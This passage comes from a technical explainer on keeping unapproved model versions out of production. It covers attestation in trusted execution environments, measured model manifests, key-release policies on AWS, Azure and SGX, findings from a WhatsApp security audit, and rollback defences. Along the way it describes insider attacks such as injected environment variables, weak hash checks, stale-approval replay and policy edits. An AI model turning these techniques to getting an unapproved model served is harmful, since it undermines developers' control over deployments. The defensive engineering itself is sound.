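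AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect a whole virtual machine, measure the machine's initial contents at launch. Other registers can record what it loads later.

### Checking the evidence

The party that checks the measurements is called the verifier. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for an encrypted model-hosting service, explains how the check works on AMD machines. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The server returns its measurements and the nonce in a statement signed with a key rooted in the chip. The verifier checks the signature against AMD's certificates and makes sure the nonce is the one it sent. It also confirms debugging is off, because a debugger could expose the protected memory.

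The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, the ones approved software should produce. If they differ, it refuses the connection. The signed statement also covers a public key whose private half stays inside the TEE. This stops the machine's operator from passing on a genuine statement from one server while sending the traffic to another.

The GPU needs its own attestation, since it holds the weights and does most of the computing. When the reviewers examined WhatsApp's service, its TEEs switched on the GPU's protected mode but never checked the GPU's attestation. Hess and colleagues, who rated this finding high severity, describe a malicious device that poses as a protected GPU, records the data and passes it to a real GPU running without protection. Meta's servers now check the GPUs and the switches between them before the main service starts.

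WhatsApp's service uses NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which typically have 80 GB of memory, so version 3 would need at least ten of them, and every one would have to pass attestation. Even then, the GPU evidence covers only firmware, drivers and security settings, and does not identify the weights in the GPU's memory.

Reference values are only as reliable as the process that produces them. The reviewers found that Meta's engineers had compiled one bootloader by hand and put it in internal storage for the deployment system to fetch. A developer could have replaced it with a version that compared only the first 4 bytes of the kernel's 32-byte hash, and colleagues would probably have approved the new measurement as part of a normal release. The developer could then have tried variations of a malicious start-up file until one matched those 4 bytes. This takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which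 an ordinary computer can easily do.

Meta now builds these components automatically from recorded source code, but outsiders still cannot reproduce the complete images, so the reviewers call the finding partially resolved. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes a stronger arrangement in which several parties build the program from the same source and confirm that they get the same binary. An engineer who wants to secretly change the program then has to do so in the source code, where reviewers can find the change.

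### Why the loader's measurement does not identify the model

After these checks, the verifier can identify the firmware, kernel and loader that are running, but not the model that the loader has read.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to write the loader so that it does not depend on any particular model's weights or architecture. The same program can then serve many models and rarely needs to change. This is sensible, because reviewers can concentrate on one stable program, and because the program image is usually not secret and so should not contain anything that belongs to the model's owner. The drawback is clear from the value that the register holds at the end:

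R₃ = H(H(H(0 || firmware) || kernel) || loader)

This formula does not depend on the weights. If the operator starts one server with version 3 and another with version 1, both registers hold R₃ and both servers pass, even with a fresh nonce, a genuine chip and correct GPU firmware.

Cohere's list of what its service measures includes the firmware, the kernel, the inference workload, the container policy, and the GPU's firmware and driver, but not the weights. The workload or the policy might still specify the weights indirectly, for instance by including their digest, but a customer would have to confirm this before treating a successful attestation as proof that a particular model is loaded. Cohere's customers mostly want assurance that nobody can read their data, and the choice of weights matters less for that.

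When a server in WhatsApp's service starts, it compares the digests of its model files with signed entries in a log. A match shows that Meta registered the files. It does not by itself show that they are the version Meta wants in service, because an older set of registered files could also have a valid entry.

### Measuring the manifest before serving starts

The solution is to measure the manifest too, before the server answers any request. One way is to put the manifest's digest inside the software image that the hardware measures at launch. Any change to the model then changes the launch measurement, and the verifier has only one value to compare. But the developer has to build and approve a new image for every new system prompt, which could become tedious. The manifest also has to leave out the image's digest, since each digest would otherwise depend on the other, but the launch measurement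 already covers the image.

The other way keeps the loader generic. The loader reads the manifest, checks its signature, computes the digest m = H(manifest), and extends the register once more:

R₄ = H(R₃ || m)

Version 1 and version 3 have different manifests, so they now produce different values of R₄. The verifier keeps a list of approved loaders and a list of approved manifests, and accepts a server only if its register matches an approved pair. The developer can release a new system prompt by approving a new manifest, without changing the loader.

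Intel's TDX has registers that software can extend after launch. AMD's launch measurement is final once the virtual machine starts, so later measurements go into a virtual TPM. The launch measurement has to cover the virtual TPM's software, or the operator could supply a fake TPM. A developer could instead put m in the attestation's free data field, where Cohere puts its public key. On its own this is weaker, because the software can write a different value there each time, whereas an extension stays in the register until the machine restarts.

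Either way, the hardware does not compare the weights in memory with the manifest. In the second design, it records whatever digest the loader gives it. Both designs rely on the loader's code, so people have to read it before they approve its measurement.

The loader must extend the register before it opens any model file, answers a request or asks for a decryption key. It should copy each block into protected memory and hash that copy. If it hashed the file on the host's disk and then read it again, the host could switch the file in between.

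The loader must also treat weights purely as data. WhatsApp's servers originally loaded weights from Python pickle files, which can run arbitrary code when a program opens them. Code hidden in a weight file could take over the loader after the loader had recorded a correct manifest. Meta has since moved to vLLM, an open-source serving program that, according to Hess and colleagues, does not load models from pickle files.

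Changing models on a running server is another risk. If an administrator can tell the loader to replace version 3 with version 1, the register will still show version 3's manifest. The loader could extend the register again for each new model, which would make the next attestation fail, but the server might answer many requests before anyone asked for one. It is safer to allow one manifest per start and require a restart for any change.

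Finally, a failed check has to stop the server. When the reviewers altered a model file in WhatsApp's service so that it no longer matched its digest, the checking program printed an error and failed, but the main service still started. The configuration ran the check first, but the setting that made the main service depend on the check's success never took effect. Meta added the missing dependency, and a test confirmed that the service no longer starts when the check fails. This mistake is easy to miss because everything works when the files are correct. An operator should therefore try to start a test server with version 3's manifest and version 1's weights, and confirm that it does not start.

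If the filter runs on a separate machine, the model server's register cannot cover it. In WhatsApp's service, for example, one TEE runs the language model, another checks its output, and an orchestrator verifies both before sending them anything. For version 3, the orchestrator would also need to confirm that both machines have loaded their parts of the same release bundle. Otherwise, version 3's weights could run with version 2's filter even though each machine passed its own check.

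### What went wrong in WhatsApp's attestation

The WhatsApp review tested this kind of arrangement on a real service. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it before launch, with full access to the source code and the deployed machines. They reported 28 findings and rated eight high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. By the end of the second fix review in May 2025, Meta had fully resolved 16, including six of the high-severity findings, and partially resolved four. The other eight were low or informational.

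The reviewers mainly worried about Meta insiders who might try to read users' messages, so their attack scenarios are about privacy. Many of the same faults would let an insider run version 1 while the attestation still showed version 3.

**Configuration loaded after measurement.** Each virtual machine read some settings from an unmeasured disk that the host supplied. One file on the disk set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. An insider could use one of these variables, LD_PRELOAD, to make a program load malicious code before its own, from a file disguised as routine data. The malicious code would run with full privileges, and the attestation would still pass. In a model server, it could record version 3's manifest and then load version 1.

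Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables, whose values can contain at most 50 letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. This blocks the injected code, but it would not be enough to control model versions. If one of the permitted variables chose the model, the value "model-v1" would satisfy these rules. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* recommends more generally that a TEE either measure each piece of data it loads or treat it as potentially hostile. A setting that selects the model has to be measured, because a harmful value can look normal.

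The reviewers found a similar gap in the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The host could supply false tables that let it write to the virtual machine's protected memory during start-up. Meta fixed this by including the expected digest of the tables in the launch measurement and having the bootloader check the supplied tables against it. Putting a manifest's digest in the measured image works the same way.

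The server's attestation did not include a nonce from the client to prove it was fresh, so the server could reuse one attestation for any number of connections. In the reviewers' scenario, Meta engineers buy an AMD processor, run the genuine WhatsApp software on it, and use a physical attack to extract the private key tied to the attestation. After doing this once, they can set up an ordinary machine inside Meta's network that presents the old attestation and reads the messages passing through it.

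Meta now includes a random value, or nonce, from the client's connection request in each attestation, and the client checks that it matches. This stops an insider from saving evidence from a server running version 3, restarting the server with version 1, and presenting the old evidence. If the evidence is also tied to a key inside the TEE, the insider would need to have stolen that key as well. A nonce shows only that the evidence was fresh when the verifier asked for it, so the verifier has to ask again after every restart.

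**Self-reported firmware levels.** AMD numbers the security updates to its firmware, and WhatsApp's client required a minimum level. But the client read that level from the attestation report, which the firmware itself fills in. An attacker could exploit a known flaw in the firmware to load malicious code that reports itself as fully up to date.

AMD's certificate for the key that signs the report was already available as a more reliable source for the firmware level. Each key is specific to one chip and one firmware level, and its certificate states that level. Firmware can derive the signing keys for lower levels than its own, but not for higher ones. The client now compares the level in the report with the level in the certificate. Hess and colleagues warn that this does not protect against every attack, since researchers have extracted keys for future levels from one older generation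 of AMD chips.

The verifier should take a model's version number from a signed manifest whose digest appears in the attestation. A status page that displays "version 3" is not evidence, because whoever replaced the model could have edited the page too.

A genuine chip can produce a valid attestation even when it is outside the developer's control. WhatsApp's client accepted a valid attestation from any suitable AMD processor, including ones outside Meta's data centres. Security researchers have published signing keys extracted from some of these chips, and anyone with such a key can sign whatever measurements they like. Meta now publishes a list of the machines it has authorised, but the reviewers consider this only a partial fix. A developer's verifier could go further and reject every chip not in the developer's own inventory.

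The client also did not distinguish Meta's production log of approved software from its test logs, which had fewer controls. An insider could have registered malicious software in a test log and then used it in production. Meta now restricts clients to a set of trusted logs. The same confusion could easily arise with version 1, because the developer has good reason to approve it for testing. Version 3's manifest therefore includes the word "production", and the verifier has to check that entry as well as the signature.

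The client originally accepted approved software of any age because approvals never expired. If researchers found a flaw in one release and Meta replaced it, an insider could have put the old release back. The old software would have answered every nonce correctly and reported accurate measurements. The reviewers rated this finding only informational, but it would be one of the most serious for a developer trying to keep version 1 out of service. Meta's approvals now expire. Those for virtual machine images last three weeks, so an image with a newly discovered flaw could still pass this check for up to three weeks after its last approval.

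## Releasing the decryption key only to an approved version

Attestation reports what a server has loaded but does not stop the server from running it. A server could accurately attest that it has loaded version 1 and keep answering users if nobody acted on the result. If the weights are encrypted, the key service can block an unapproved version by refusing to release the key, which leaves the server with 800 GB of unreadable data and unable to run the model.

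### Envelope encryption

Key services handle small secrets, so sending 800 GB of weights through one would be impractical. Developers therefore use two keys, an arrangement known as envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a key encryption key, which stays in the key service, encrypts or "wraps" the data key. The wrapped data key is short and useless to anyone who can't get the key service to unwrap it, so the developer can store it beside the encrypted weights.

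This also makes it easy to change who may decrypt the weights. To move version 3 to a new key encryption key with a stricter policy, the developer rewraps only the data key, typically 32 bytes, and leaves the 800 GB of weights alone. Rewrapping does not help if someone has already obtained the data key, because that key still decrypts the old file. The developer then has to re-encrypt the weights and delete the old copies, but any stolen copy remains readable with the old key.

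AWS (Amazon Web Services) and Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, release different keys to a TEE. When a server in a TEE requests a new data key from AWS, it receives two encrypted copies, one under the key encryption key for storage and one that only that TEE can open. The key encryption key stays in AWS's key service. Azure's key service sends the stored key itself into the TEE, as described in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*. If that key encrypts the data keys of all three versions, a server that receives it for version 3 can also open version 1, and the log will show only one request.

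Encryption can also tie a file to its label. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service that releases a model key after attestation. They encrypted a small private adapter with AES-256-GCM, a standard method that can also detect changes to an unencrypted label attached to the data. Their label includes the manifest version, the adapter's identity and a digest of its contents. If someone relabels version 1's file as version 3, decryption fails, but anyone with the key can still decrypt the file under its true label.

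A single AES-GCM message can hold at most about 68.7 GB, so an 800 GB file must be split into at least 12 pieces. A natural choice would be to encrypt the same 4 MB blocks that the loader hashes, using a different nonce for each of the 200,000 blocks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are so large that encrypting many models with one key can exceed a cipher's safe limits, which is another reason to give each version its own data key.

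### The release exchange

When a server starts, the loader and the key service go through these steps.

1. The loader reads the manifest and records its digest in a measurement register.
2. It creates a temporary key pair inside the TEE. The private key never leaves protected memory.
3. It gets a nonce from the key service and asks the hardware for an attestation that covers the measurements, the nonce and the temporary public key.
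4. It sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the key service.
5. The key service checks the hardware's signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the key release policy.
6. If everything matches, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The loader recovers the data key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and checks each block against the manifest.

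Apart from the nonce and the manifest, this is the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic. In their design, ordinary software on the host carries every message, because the TEE has no other way to reach the network. The host gets nothing useful from these messages, because it has access only to encrypted keys. But if the attestation left out the TEE's public key, the host could send a genuine attestation with its own public key. The key service would then encrypt the data key with the host's public key, and the host could decrypt it.

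AWS puts the encrypted data key in a separate field of its reply and leaves the usual field for the unencrypted key empty. According to AWS, a caller can't sign the attestation with its own certificate.

On Azure, a separate attestation service checks the hardware evidence and issues a signed token that lists what it found. The key service then compares the token with the policy. Microsoft states that a token is valid for eight hours, so it may describe the server's state up to eight hours earlier. But the key service encrypts its reply to the public key in the token, so an old token is of little use to anyone without the matching private key.

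The exchange has to cover the GPUs too. In one design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the loader decrypts the weights in the CPU's TEE and encrypts them again for the GPU. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a reference design for hosting encrypted models, requires every component that can access unencrypted weights to be inside the attested boundary. The loader should therefore finish checking the GPUs before it requests the key.

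Li and colleagues tested whether an altered server could get a key. Their service received the key in all three normal starts. They then changed the program but left its reported name the same, and separately changed the boot parameters. Both servers failed the measurement check, and neither received a key. The researchers also altered the context of existing attestations in 18 ways, and the verifier rejected all 18. They tried only two tampered starts, and the model had only 0.6 billion parameters and ran without a GPU.

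Their setup also shows how operators end up loosening a policy. The strict policy required up-to-date platform firmware, but the cloud machines reported theirs as out of date, so the researchers ran their experiments under a policy that explicitly accepted the old firmware. A company whose whole fleet failed a check at once would be under much more pressure to do the same.

### Exact digest, signer or minimum version

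A key release policy sets conditions on the claims in an attestation. In Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, each condition has a claim name, an operator such as "equals", and a value. The developer groups conditions under "allOf", which requires all of them to hold, or "anyOf", which requires only one. A condition on a missing claim counts as unmet, which is safer than counting it as met.

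The strictest policy lists the exact digest of each approved loader. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes conditions of this type for the company's isolated virtual machines. One condition covers PCR0, the digest of the whole program image, and others cover the remaining registers. Only listed builds can get the key, so the developer has to add each new build to the policy before deploying it. This policy typically fails because nobody removes old entries. If the developer updates the loader every two weeks, the policy will then accept 27 loaders after a year.

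An exact-match check is also only as reliable as the platform's method of computing the digest. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) found that PCR0 covers the parts of an image joined end to end without marking the boundaries, so someone could move bytes from the start of one part to the end of the part before it without changing PCR0. The reviewers knew of no way to exploit this at the time, but recommended also checking PCR1 and PCR2, which cover smaller groups of parts.

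A policy can instead accept any loader signed by the developer. On AWS, the policy does this with a condition on PCR8, the digest of the signing certificate. The developer can then update the loader without changing the policy. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* recommends combining PCR8 with PCR3, which identifies the host server's access role, for the best flexibility. However, the policy also accepts every old loader the developer signed with that certificate, including any with a known flaw.

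A stolen signing key would be even worse, because the thief could approve a new malicious loader without changing the policy. Trail of Bits criticises AWS's documented signing procedure, in which the developer copies the private key to a cloud server, and recommends signing on an offline machine instead. A certificate's expiry date gives some protection, since AWS's launch tool does not start an image whose certificate has expired.

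A minimum version is a compromise between the two. The developer gives each loader a security version number, which goes up when a release fixes a security problem, and the policy accepts any signed loader at or above a set number. With simplified claim names, an Azure policy might contain:

```
"allOf": [
  { "claim": "signer",  "equals": "developer" },
  { "claim": "product", "equals": "model-loader" },
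  { "claim": "svn",     "greaterOrEquals": 3 }
]
```

Routine updates need no policy change. After a security fix, the developer raises the version number in the new loader, deploys it everywhere and then raises the minimum. The control fails if someone forgets to raise either number or assigns a high number to something that shouldn't have one. The helpful-only copy called "version 4" would pass such a test, so a minimum version number works better for loaders than for models.

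Azure's documentation is inconsistent about whether this policy would work. Microsoft's policy grammar lists "greaterOrEquals" as an operator, but its text says that only "equals" is allowed in the first iteration. Microsoft repeats the restriction in its guide to releasing keys to virtual machines. However, *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes a condition that uses "greater" to require a version number above 1. The pages may date from different stages of the product, so a developer needs to test the operator before relying on it.

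In the published example, "greater" excludes the number itself, so an engineer who writes 3 to allow version 3 will lock that version out. The example also requires one exact program digest, so no newer build can pass, whatever its version number.

AWS's conditions for Nitro Enclaves compare text, and a digest does not show which of two builds is newer, so a developer using them has to list exact digests or rely on the signer. AWS also allows conditions on custom registers, and the loader could record the manifest's digest in one. One of Microsoft's examples similarly requires an exact hash of the policy that sets which containers (packaged programs) a server may run.

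An exact match on the manifest is probably the safest choice for the 800 GB model, because version numbers do not reliably indicate how safe a model is. The loader's policy can use either exact digests or a minimum version, depending on how often the loader changes.

### Old loaders and old weights

Because one loader can serve many models, the key service has to control both which loader runs and which weights it loads. Suppose an old loader keeps serving when the filter fails to start, and the current loader fixes this flaw. The developer wants only the current loader to run, and only with version 3.

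If all versions share one key, its policy specifies the current loader. If each version has its own key, each key's policy specifies the loader that was current when the developer released that version. With a measured manifest, the production policy requires the digests of both the current loader and version 3's manifest.

| | Version 1's weights | Version 3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old loader | Shared key: stopped. Per-version keys: runs. Measured manifest: stopped. | Shared key: stopped. Per-version keys: stopped. Measured manifest: stopped. |
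| Current loader | Shared key: runs. Per-version keys: stopped. Measured manifest: stopped. | Runs in all three cases, as intended. |

The shared key doesn't stop someone from running version 1's weights with the current loader, because the policy checks only the program. Anyone who can replace a stored file could do this. A policy based on the signer would be worse, because the old loader would also get the shared key and all four combinations of loader and weights would run.

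Per-version keys prevent the swap, but a server can still run the old loader with version 1's weights. That combination satisfies the release policy for version 1's key, which hasn't changed since version 1 was released. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of a related attack called "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", in which the attacker runs a retired program with a known flaw and uses the flaw to take over the TEE. The TEE can still get keys because nobody removed its access. Developers therefore have to stop version 1's policy from releasing its key, as well as write a good policy for version 3.

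A measured manifest stops all three unwanted combinations, but if the versions share a key, this depends on the loader checking that the decrypted weights match the manifest. An attacker could give the current loader version 3's manifest and version 1's weights. The attestation would then match the policy, and the key service would release a key that decrypts both versions' weights. If each version has its own key, version 3's key can't decrypt version 1's weights, so a bug in the loader's check does less damage. A developer should use both controls, because a second 32-byte key adds almost no overhead and the manifest also covers the filter and other parts that no weight key protects.

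If testers run version 1 with the current loader and a test manifest, version 1's key policy has to accept that pair, and a production server could load the same pair. The policy must therefore also restrict which machine can get the key. On AWS, it could check PCR4, which identifies the host server, and one of Microsoft's examples requires a particular virtual machine's ID.

### Sealing keys tied to a version number

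Some processors can enforce a minimum version without a key service. Intel SGX, a TEE that protects a single program, lets that program encrypt, or "seal", data for later use. The processor derives the sealing key from a secret in the chip and the program's identity. The developer can base that identity either on the program's digest or on the combination of its signer, product number and security version number.

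With the exact digest, even a small update changes the key, and the new program can't open the old program's data. With the signer option, a program whose security version number is v can request the key for any number s, but the processor provides it only if

s ≤ v.

A loader with number 2 can get the keys for 1 and 2, but a request for key 3 returns an error. A loader with number 3 can get all three. Software can therefore open data sealed at its own version or an older one, but not at a newer one. AMD's firmware keys, described earlier, follow the same rule.

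Intel designed the rule this way so that people do not lose their data when they update a program. For model versions, it gives the developer only half the protection they need. An old loader can't open weights sealed under number 3, but the current loader can open version 1's weights if someone sealed them under number 1. A shared key also allows this combination. Raising the loader's version number will not fix it, because a higher number gives access to more old keys. The loader needs a separate rule about which weights to accept, such as a measured manifest.

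A later SGX feature could supply part of that rule. According to Fortanix's *Upcoming Intel® SGX Features Explained*, a program can have a 64-byte configuration value with its own 2-byte version number. The value is not part of the program's signature, but it appears in the attestation and can affect the sealing key. A developer could use the manifest's SHA-256 digest as the value, since it is only 32 bytes. Version 1 and version 3 would then get different sealing keys under the same loader.

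Intel explains that each sealing key is unique to one processor, so sealing does not suit a fleet of servers. It could instead store version 3's data key on one machine, so that the machine can restart during a key service outage. But that machine would no longer need permission to decrypt the weights, and could go on doing so even if the developer later tightened the policy.

### Where the key service runs

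The simplest place for the key service is the cloud provider's key management system, in the developer's account. It may already support attestation conditions, in which case the developer would have little to build. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever controls the account can change the decryption policy. In their example, an attacker takes over an AWS administrator's account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key and edits the policy to allow decryption. A similar edit could allow version 1 to run in production.

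Using the provider's system also means trusting the provider. Trail of Bits notes that AWS owns both the servers and the key that signs their attestations, so the check fails if AWS is compromised or dishonest. With Intel SGX, Intel controls the attestation keys, but a different company can run the machines.

A developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, perhaps with another provider or on its own premises. An attacker who controls the cloud account can then no longer edit the policy, but someone has to administer the new machine, and an attacker could target that person. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's claim that this setup eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy therefore seems too strong. The developer also has to protect the keys, secure the network connection and check attestations correctly. The WhatsApp review found several faults in that kind of checking,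 including a missing nonce and confusion between test and production approvals.

The key service can also run inside the TEE that serves the model. It generates the key there, and the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report on securing model weights as effectively requiring this arrangement for its two highest security levels. The arrangement could also make a policy edit harder to hide if the policy is part of the measured program, because changing the policy would then change the measurement.

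Running the key service inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is the hardest option to operate. Some TEEs have no lasting storage, so the service may have to keep running and hold its keys in memory. If every instance stopped, the keys would be lost, and the developer would need a backup of the weights to encrypt again. The key service wouldn't protect that backup, so an engineer could restore the wrong version from it. For most developers, the cloud provider's key service, with strict limits on policy changes, is probably a better start than one they can't run reliably.

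### Who may change the policy

The limits on decryption are easy to misconfigure. According to AWS, if a developer creates a key without writing a policy, the default policy gives the owning account full access and lets the account's general permission rules, known as IAM policies, allow decryption. The security company Anjuna explains in *Updating the KMS Policy to Authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* that any administrator of those rules can then write one that bypasses the attestation condition, even though the condition remains in the key's policy.

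AWS suggests narrowing the default key policy so that it allows everything except decryption. An administrator could still bypass the restriction by first editing the policy to restore that permission. A rule that explicitly denies decryption without the right attestation is stronger because on AWS it overrides permissions granted elsewhere, but anyone allowed to edit the policy could delete the rule. The developer can check for gaps by requesting decryption from an administrator's account without any attestation and confirming that AWS refuses.

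On Azure, the developer attaches the release policy when creating the key. A sample reply from Microsoft includes an "immutable" field set to false, which suggests a developer can lock a policy permanently. A locked policy would suit version 3, since its manifest should never change. When the loader changed, the developer could create a new key with a new locked policy and use it to rewrap the same data key. Azure would keep releasing the old key to the old loader until the developer disabled that key.

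If the policy must stay editable, more than one person should have to approve each change. For example, the key service could accept a new policy only if two of three named approvers have signed its exact text, each with a key on a separate hardware device. This would prevent a dishonest approver from changing the policy alone, while still allowing changes when one approver is absent.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each approver's account in a given year. If any of the three people can edit the policy alone, the attacker has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.99³) of being able to edit it. If two must sign, the chance falls to about 0.03% (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). This assumes the takeovers are independent. They often would not be, since one phishing message could fool all three people, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller than a hundredfold.

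The key service itself has to enforce the rule. If the approvals exist only in a ticketing system, an administrator who can edit the policy directly can skip them. Approvers also need access to the model inventory so they can look up each digest before they sign.

Granting an approval carries more risk than revoking one, so a developer could reasonably let one person revoke approval for a loader or manifest but require two people to grant it. A malicious employee acting alone could then cause an outage by revoking approval for version 3, but could not put version 1 into service.

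For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline by default and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. An attacker who gains access at any other time can't query it. This would be awkward for version 3, because a new server might need its key at 3 a.m. during a surge in traffic, but it suits version 1 better, since testers can schedule their work. The developer could keep version 3's key online and put version 1's key in a separate service that is normally off.

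Operators can use the log of key requests to catch what the policy misses. AWS records the measurements from attested requests, so an operator can set an alert for any request from a loader or manifest that is not on the current production list. Refused requests are also worth investigating, because a correctly configured production server does not need version 1's key.

### Tests that must fail

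A policy that accepts too much causes no trouble in daily use, so the developer has to test whether it refuses requests it shouldn't accept. The current loader should first request version 3's key with version 3's manifest, and this request has to succeed. Without this check, a broken network connection could make every later request fail, and the developer could mistake those failures for correct refusals. The developer should repeat the tests after each change to the policy.

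The current loader requests version 1's key twice, once with version 1's manifest and once with version 3's. The key service must refuse both requests. If it releases the key, the cause may be that the two versions share a key, or that version 1's policy still accepts the current loader because a tester once needed that access.

Next, the developer has an old loader request version 3's key. If the key service releases it, the policy usually either accepts any loader the developer has signed or still lists an old digest. If the policy sets a minimum version, the developer should test one loader just below the minimum and another exactly at it. The key service should refuse the first and release the key to the second. This test also shows whether Azure's "greaterOrEquals" works as its name suggests.

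The remaining test is to request the key from debug mode, which lets the operator inspect a running TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if weights can be decrypted in debug mode, someone can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too. AWS replaces a debug enclave's measurements with zeros and states that such an attestation can't be used to prove anything, but Anjuna says that PCR3 and PCR4 keep their real values. If so, a policy that checks only the host's role or identity might release a key to a debug enclave.

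Copying a sample policy can also be risky. One from Anjuna has zeros where the program's digest belongs, next to a warning that debug enclaves must never get production secrets. An engineer who pasted the sample without replacing the zeros would be configuring AWS to approve debug enclaves.

On SGX, a program can have the same digest whether debugging is on or off, so the policy needs a separate condition that debugging is off. A sample policy from Intel includes this condition. Microsoft's SGX examples do not, though Azure's attestation service might reject a debug program earlier. The developer should test the condition by requesting the key in debug mode with the approved loader and version 3's manifest, so that debug mode is the only thing wrong with the request. Each version's key needs the same test because each has its own policy, which could lack the condition.

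## Retiring old versions and preventing reuse of old approvals

A key release policy that passes every test today can still fail later if someone restores an older copy of it. Encryption hides the old policy and a signature shows that the developer wrote it, but neither shows that it is still in force. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, call such data "authentic yet stale". Restoring it is called a rollback or replay attack.

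*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a rollback attack with a bank account kept by a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The account holds 300, and the owner pays it all out. An attacker who controls the operating system restarts the program and gives it the encrypted file saved when the balance was 300. The file decrypts correctly, and the money can be spent again, because the processor keeps no record of earlier runs. The attacker could also run two copies of the program, sending payments to one and balance checks to the other.

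A key service inside a TEE has the same weakness. Suppose its saved policy approved versions 2 and 3 last month and approves only version 3 today. If the host restores last month's policy file and restarts the service, version 2 is approved again. If the host runs two copies of the service, the developer may remove version 2 from one copy while production servers get their keys from the other, which still approves it.

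Encrypting the disk doesn't stop an attacker from restoring old files. *CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting the stored files of cloud programs, points out that two earlier file protection systems for trusted execution environments (TEEs) kept their integrity records in the ordinary file system, so an attacker could roll back the files and the records together.

### The retirement procedure

Suppose version 3 has replaced version 2 on the production servers, and the developer wants production to stop accepting version 2. Each version has its own key, and version 3 came with a new loader. The developer works through five steps, and if it stops before finishing all five, version 2 can still get back into production.

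1. **Raise the minimum version.** The developer raises the lowest loader number that the key service accepts from 2 to 3. The old loader no longer passes this rule, but a policy may also list the old loader's exact digest as an alternative. The rule also does not mention weights, so the current loader can still request version 2's key.
2. **Remove the old measurements.** The developer deletes the old loader's digest and the digest of version 2's manifest from every production policy. New servers can no longer get version 2's key. Servers that got it yesterday still hold it in memory and keep answering users.
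3. **End running sessions.** The developer restarts every server that loaded version 2. A machine that saved a sealed copy of the data key can load version 2 again without asking the key service.
4. **Deal with cached keys.** The developer deletes sealed and backed-up copies of the data key, including those on machines that were switched off during step 3. The key service can still unwrap the data key, so a mistaken edit or a restored policy would bring version 2 back.
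5. **Disable or destroy the old key.** The developer disables or destroys the key encryption key for version 2. Restoring the old policy then achieves nothing while the key stays disabled, although anyone who already extracted the data key or the decrypted weights still has them.

The last step is only possible because each version has its own key. If versions 2 and 3 shared a key, destroying it would make version 3 unreadable too.

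In step 3, restarting 200 servers ten at a time takes at least 53 minutes if each server takes 160 seconds to read the weights. In an urgent retirement, the developer can first stop the load balancer from sending requests to servers that still run version 2.

Step 4 is the least certain, because someone may have copied the file before it was deleted. A safer design makes cached keys expire quickly, so that the loader must ask the key service to renew them. But the loader then needs a clock that the host cannot turn back. According to Intel, programs in its SGX TEE on Linux servers cannot get trusted time from SGX itself, and some cloud providers use a remote time source instead. For most fleets, it is probably simpler not to cache keys and to accept that no server can start during a key service outage.

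*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes PALÆMON, a key service that automates part of step 2. Gregor, Ozga and colleagues built it for a machine learning company that wanted to limit how many models a customer could produce with its software. The customer might otherwise have rolled the software back to an earlier state and produced more. A PALÆMON policy lists the permitted program digests and a digest of the files each program uses. Changing the policy needs approval from at least f + 1 board members, where f is the number who might be careless or dishonest.

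One PALÆMON policy can import the approved list of another, and a program runs only if both policies permit it. If a developer keeps one central list of approved loaders and 30 services import it, removing a loader from that list revokes its approval for all 30. A mistaken deletion could also cause 30 outages, so it makes sense to try the change on one service first.

PALÆMON also puts time limits on the certificates its own instances use to identify themselves, so an outdated instance that nobody switched off eventually loses its certificate. Model servers could work the same way. The load balancer would refuse any server with an expired certificate, so step 3 would eventually catch machines missing from the developer's list.

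### Monotonic counters

To detect a restored policy, the key service needs a small amount of memory that an attacker cannot roll back. A monotonic counter works because authorized users can raise its value but nobody can lower it.

Burke and colleagues describe the usual method. The service hashes every object in its saved state and combines the hashes into one digest D. It reads the counter value c, signs H(D || c), and stores the signature with the state. When it next starts, it checks the signature, compares the stored c with the counter's current value, and checks the objects against D.

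Suppose the policy approving versions 2 and 3 was sealed in this way at counter 7. When the developer removes version 2, the service raises the counter to 8 and seals the new policy at 8. An attacker then restores the old policy file. Its signature is valid, but it contains a 7 and the counter is at 8, so the service refuses to load it. The attacker can't change the 7 to an 8 without breaking the signature.

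Crashes complicate this because the service raises the counter and saves the file in separate steps. If it crashes after raising the counter to 8 but before saving, the newest file is still marked 7. The service then rejects its own latest state and stays down until someone intervenes.

Saving first avoids that problem but is less secure. Niu, Peng and colleagues (2022) explain in *Narrator* that an attacker who controls when the program stops can create several files with the same number. Suppose an approver changes an unrelated setting, and the attacker crashes the service after it saves a file sealed at 8 but before it raises the counter. The service restarts from state 7. The developer then removes version 2, and the service saves another file sealed at 8 and raises the counter. The attacker can restore the earlier file, which has the right number and still approves version 2. Niu and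 colleagues therefore keep a digest of the current state in the protected memory instead of a number, since two different files cannot share a digest.

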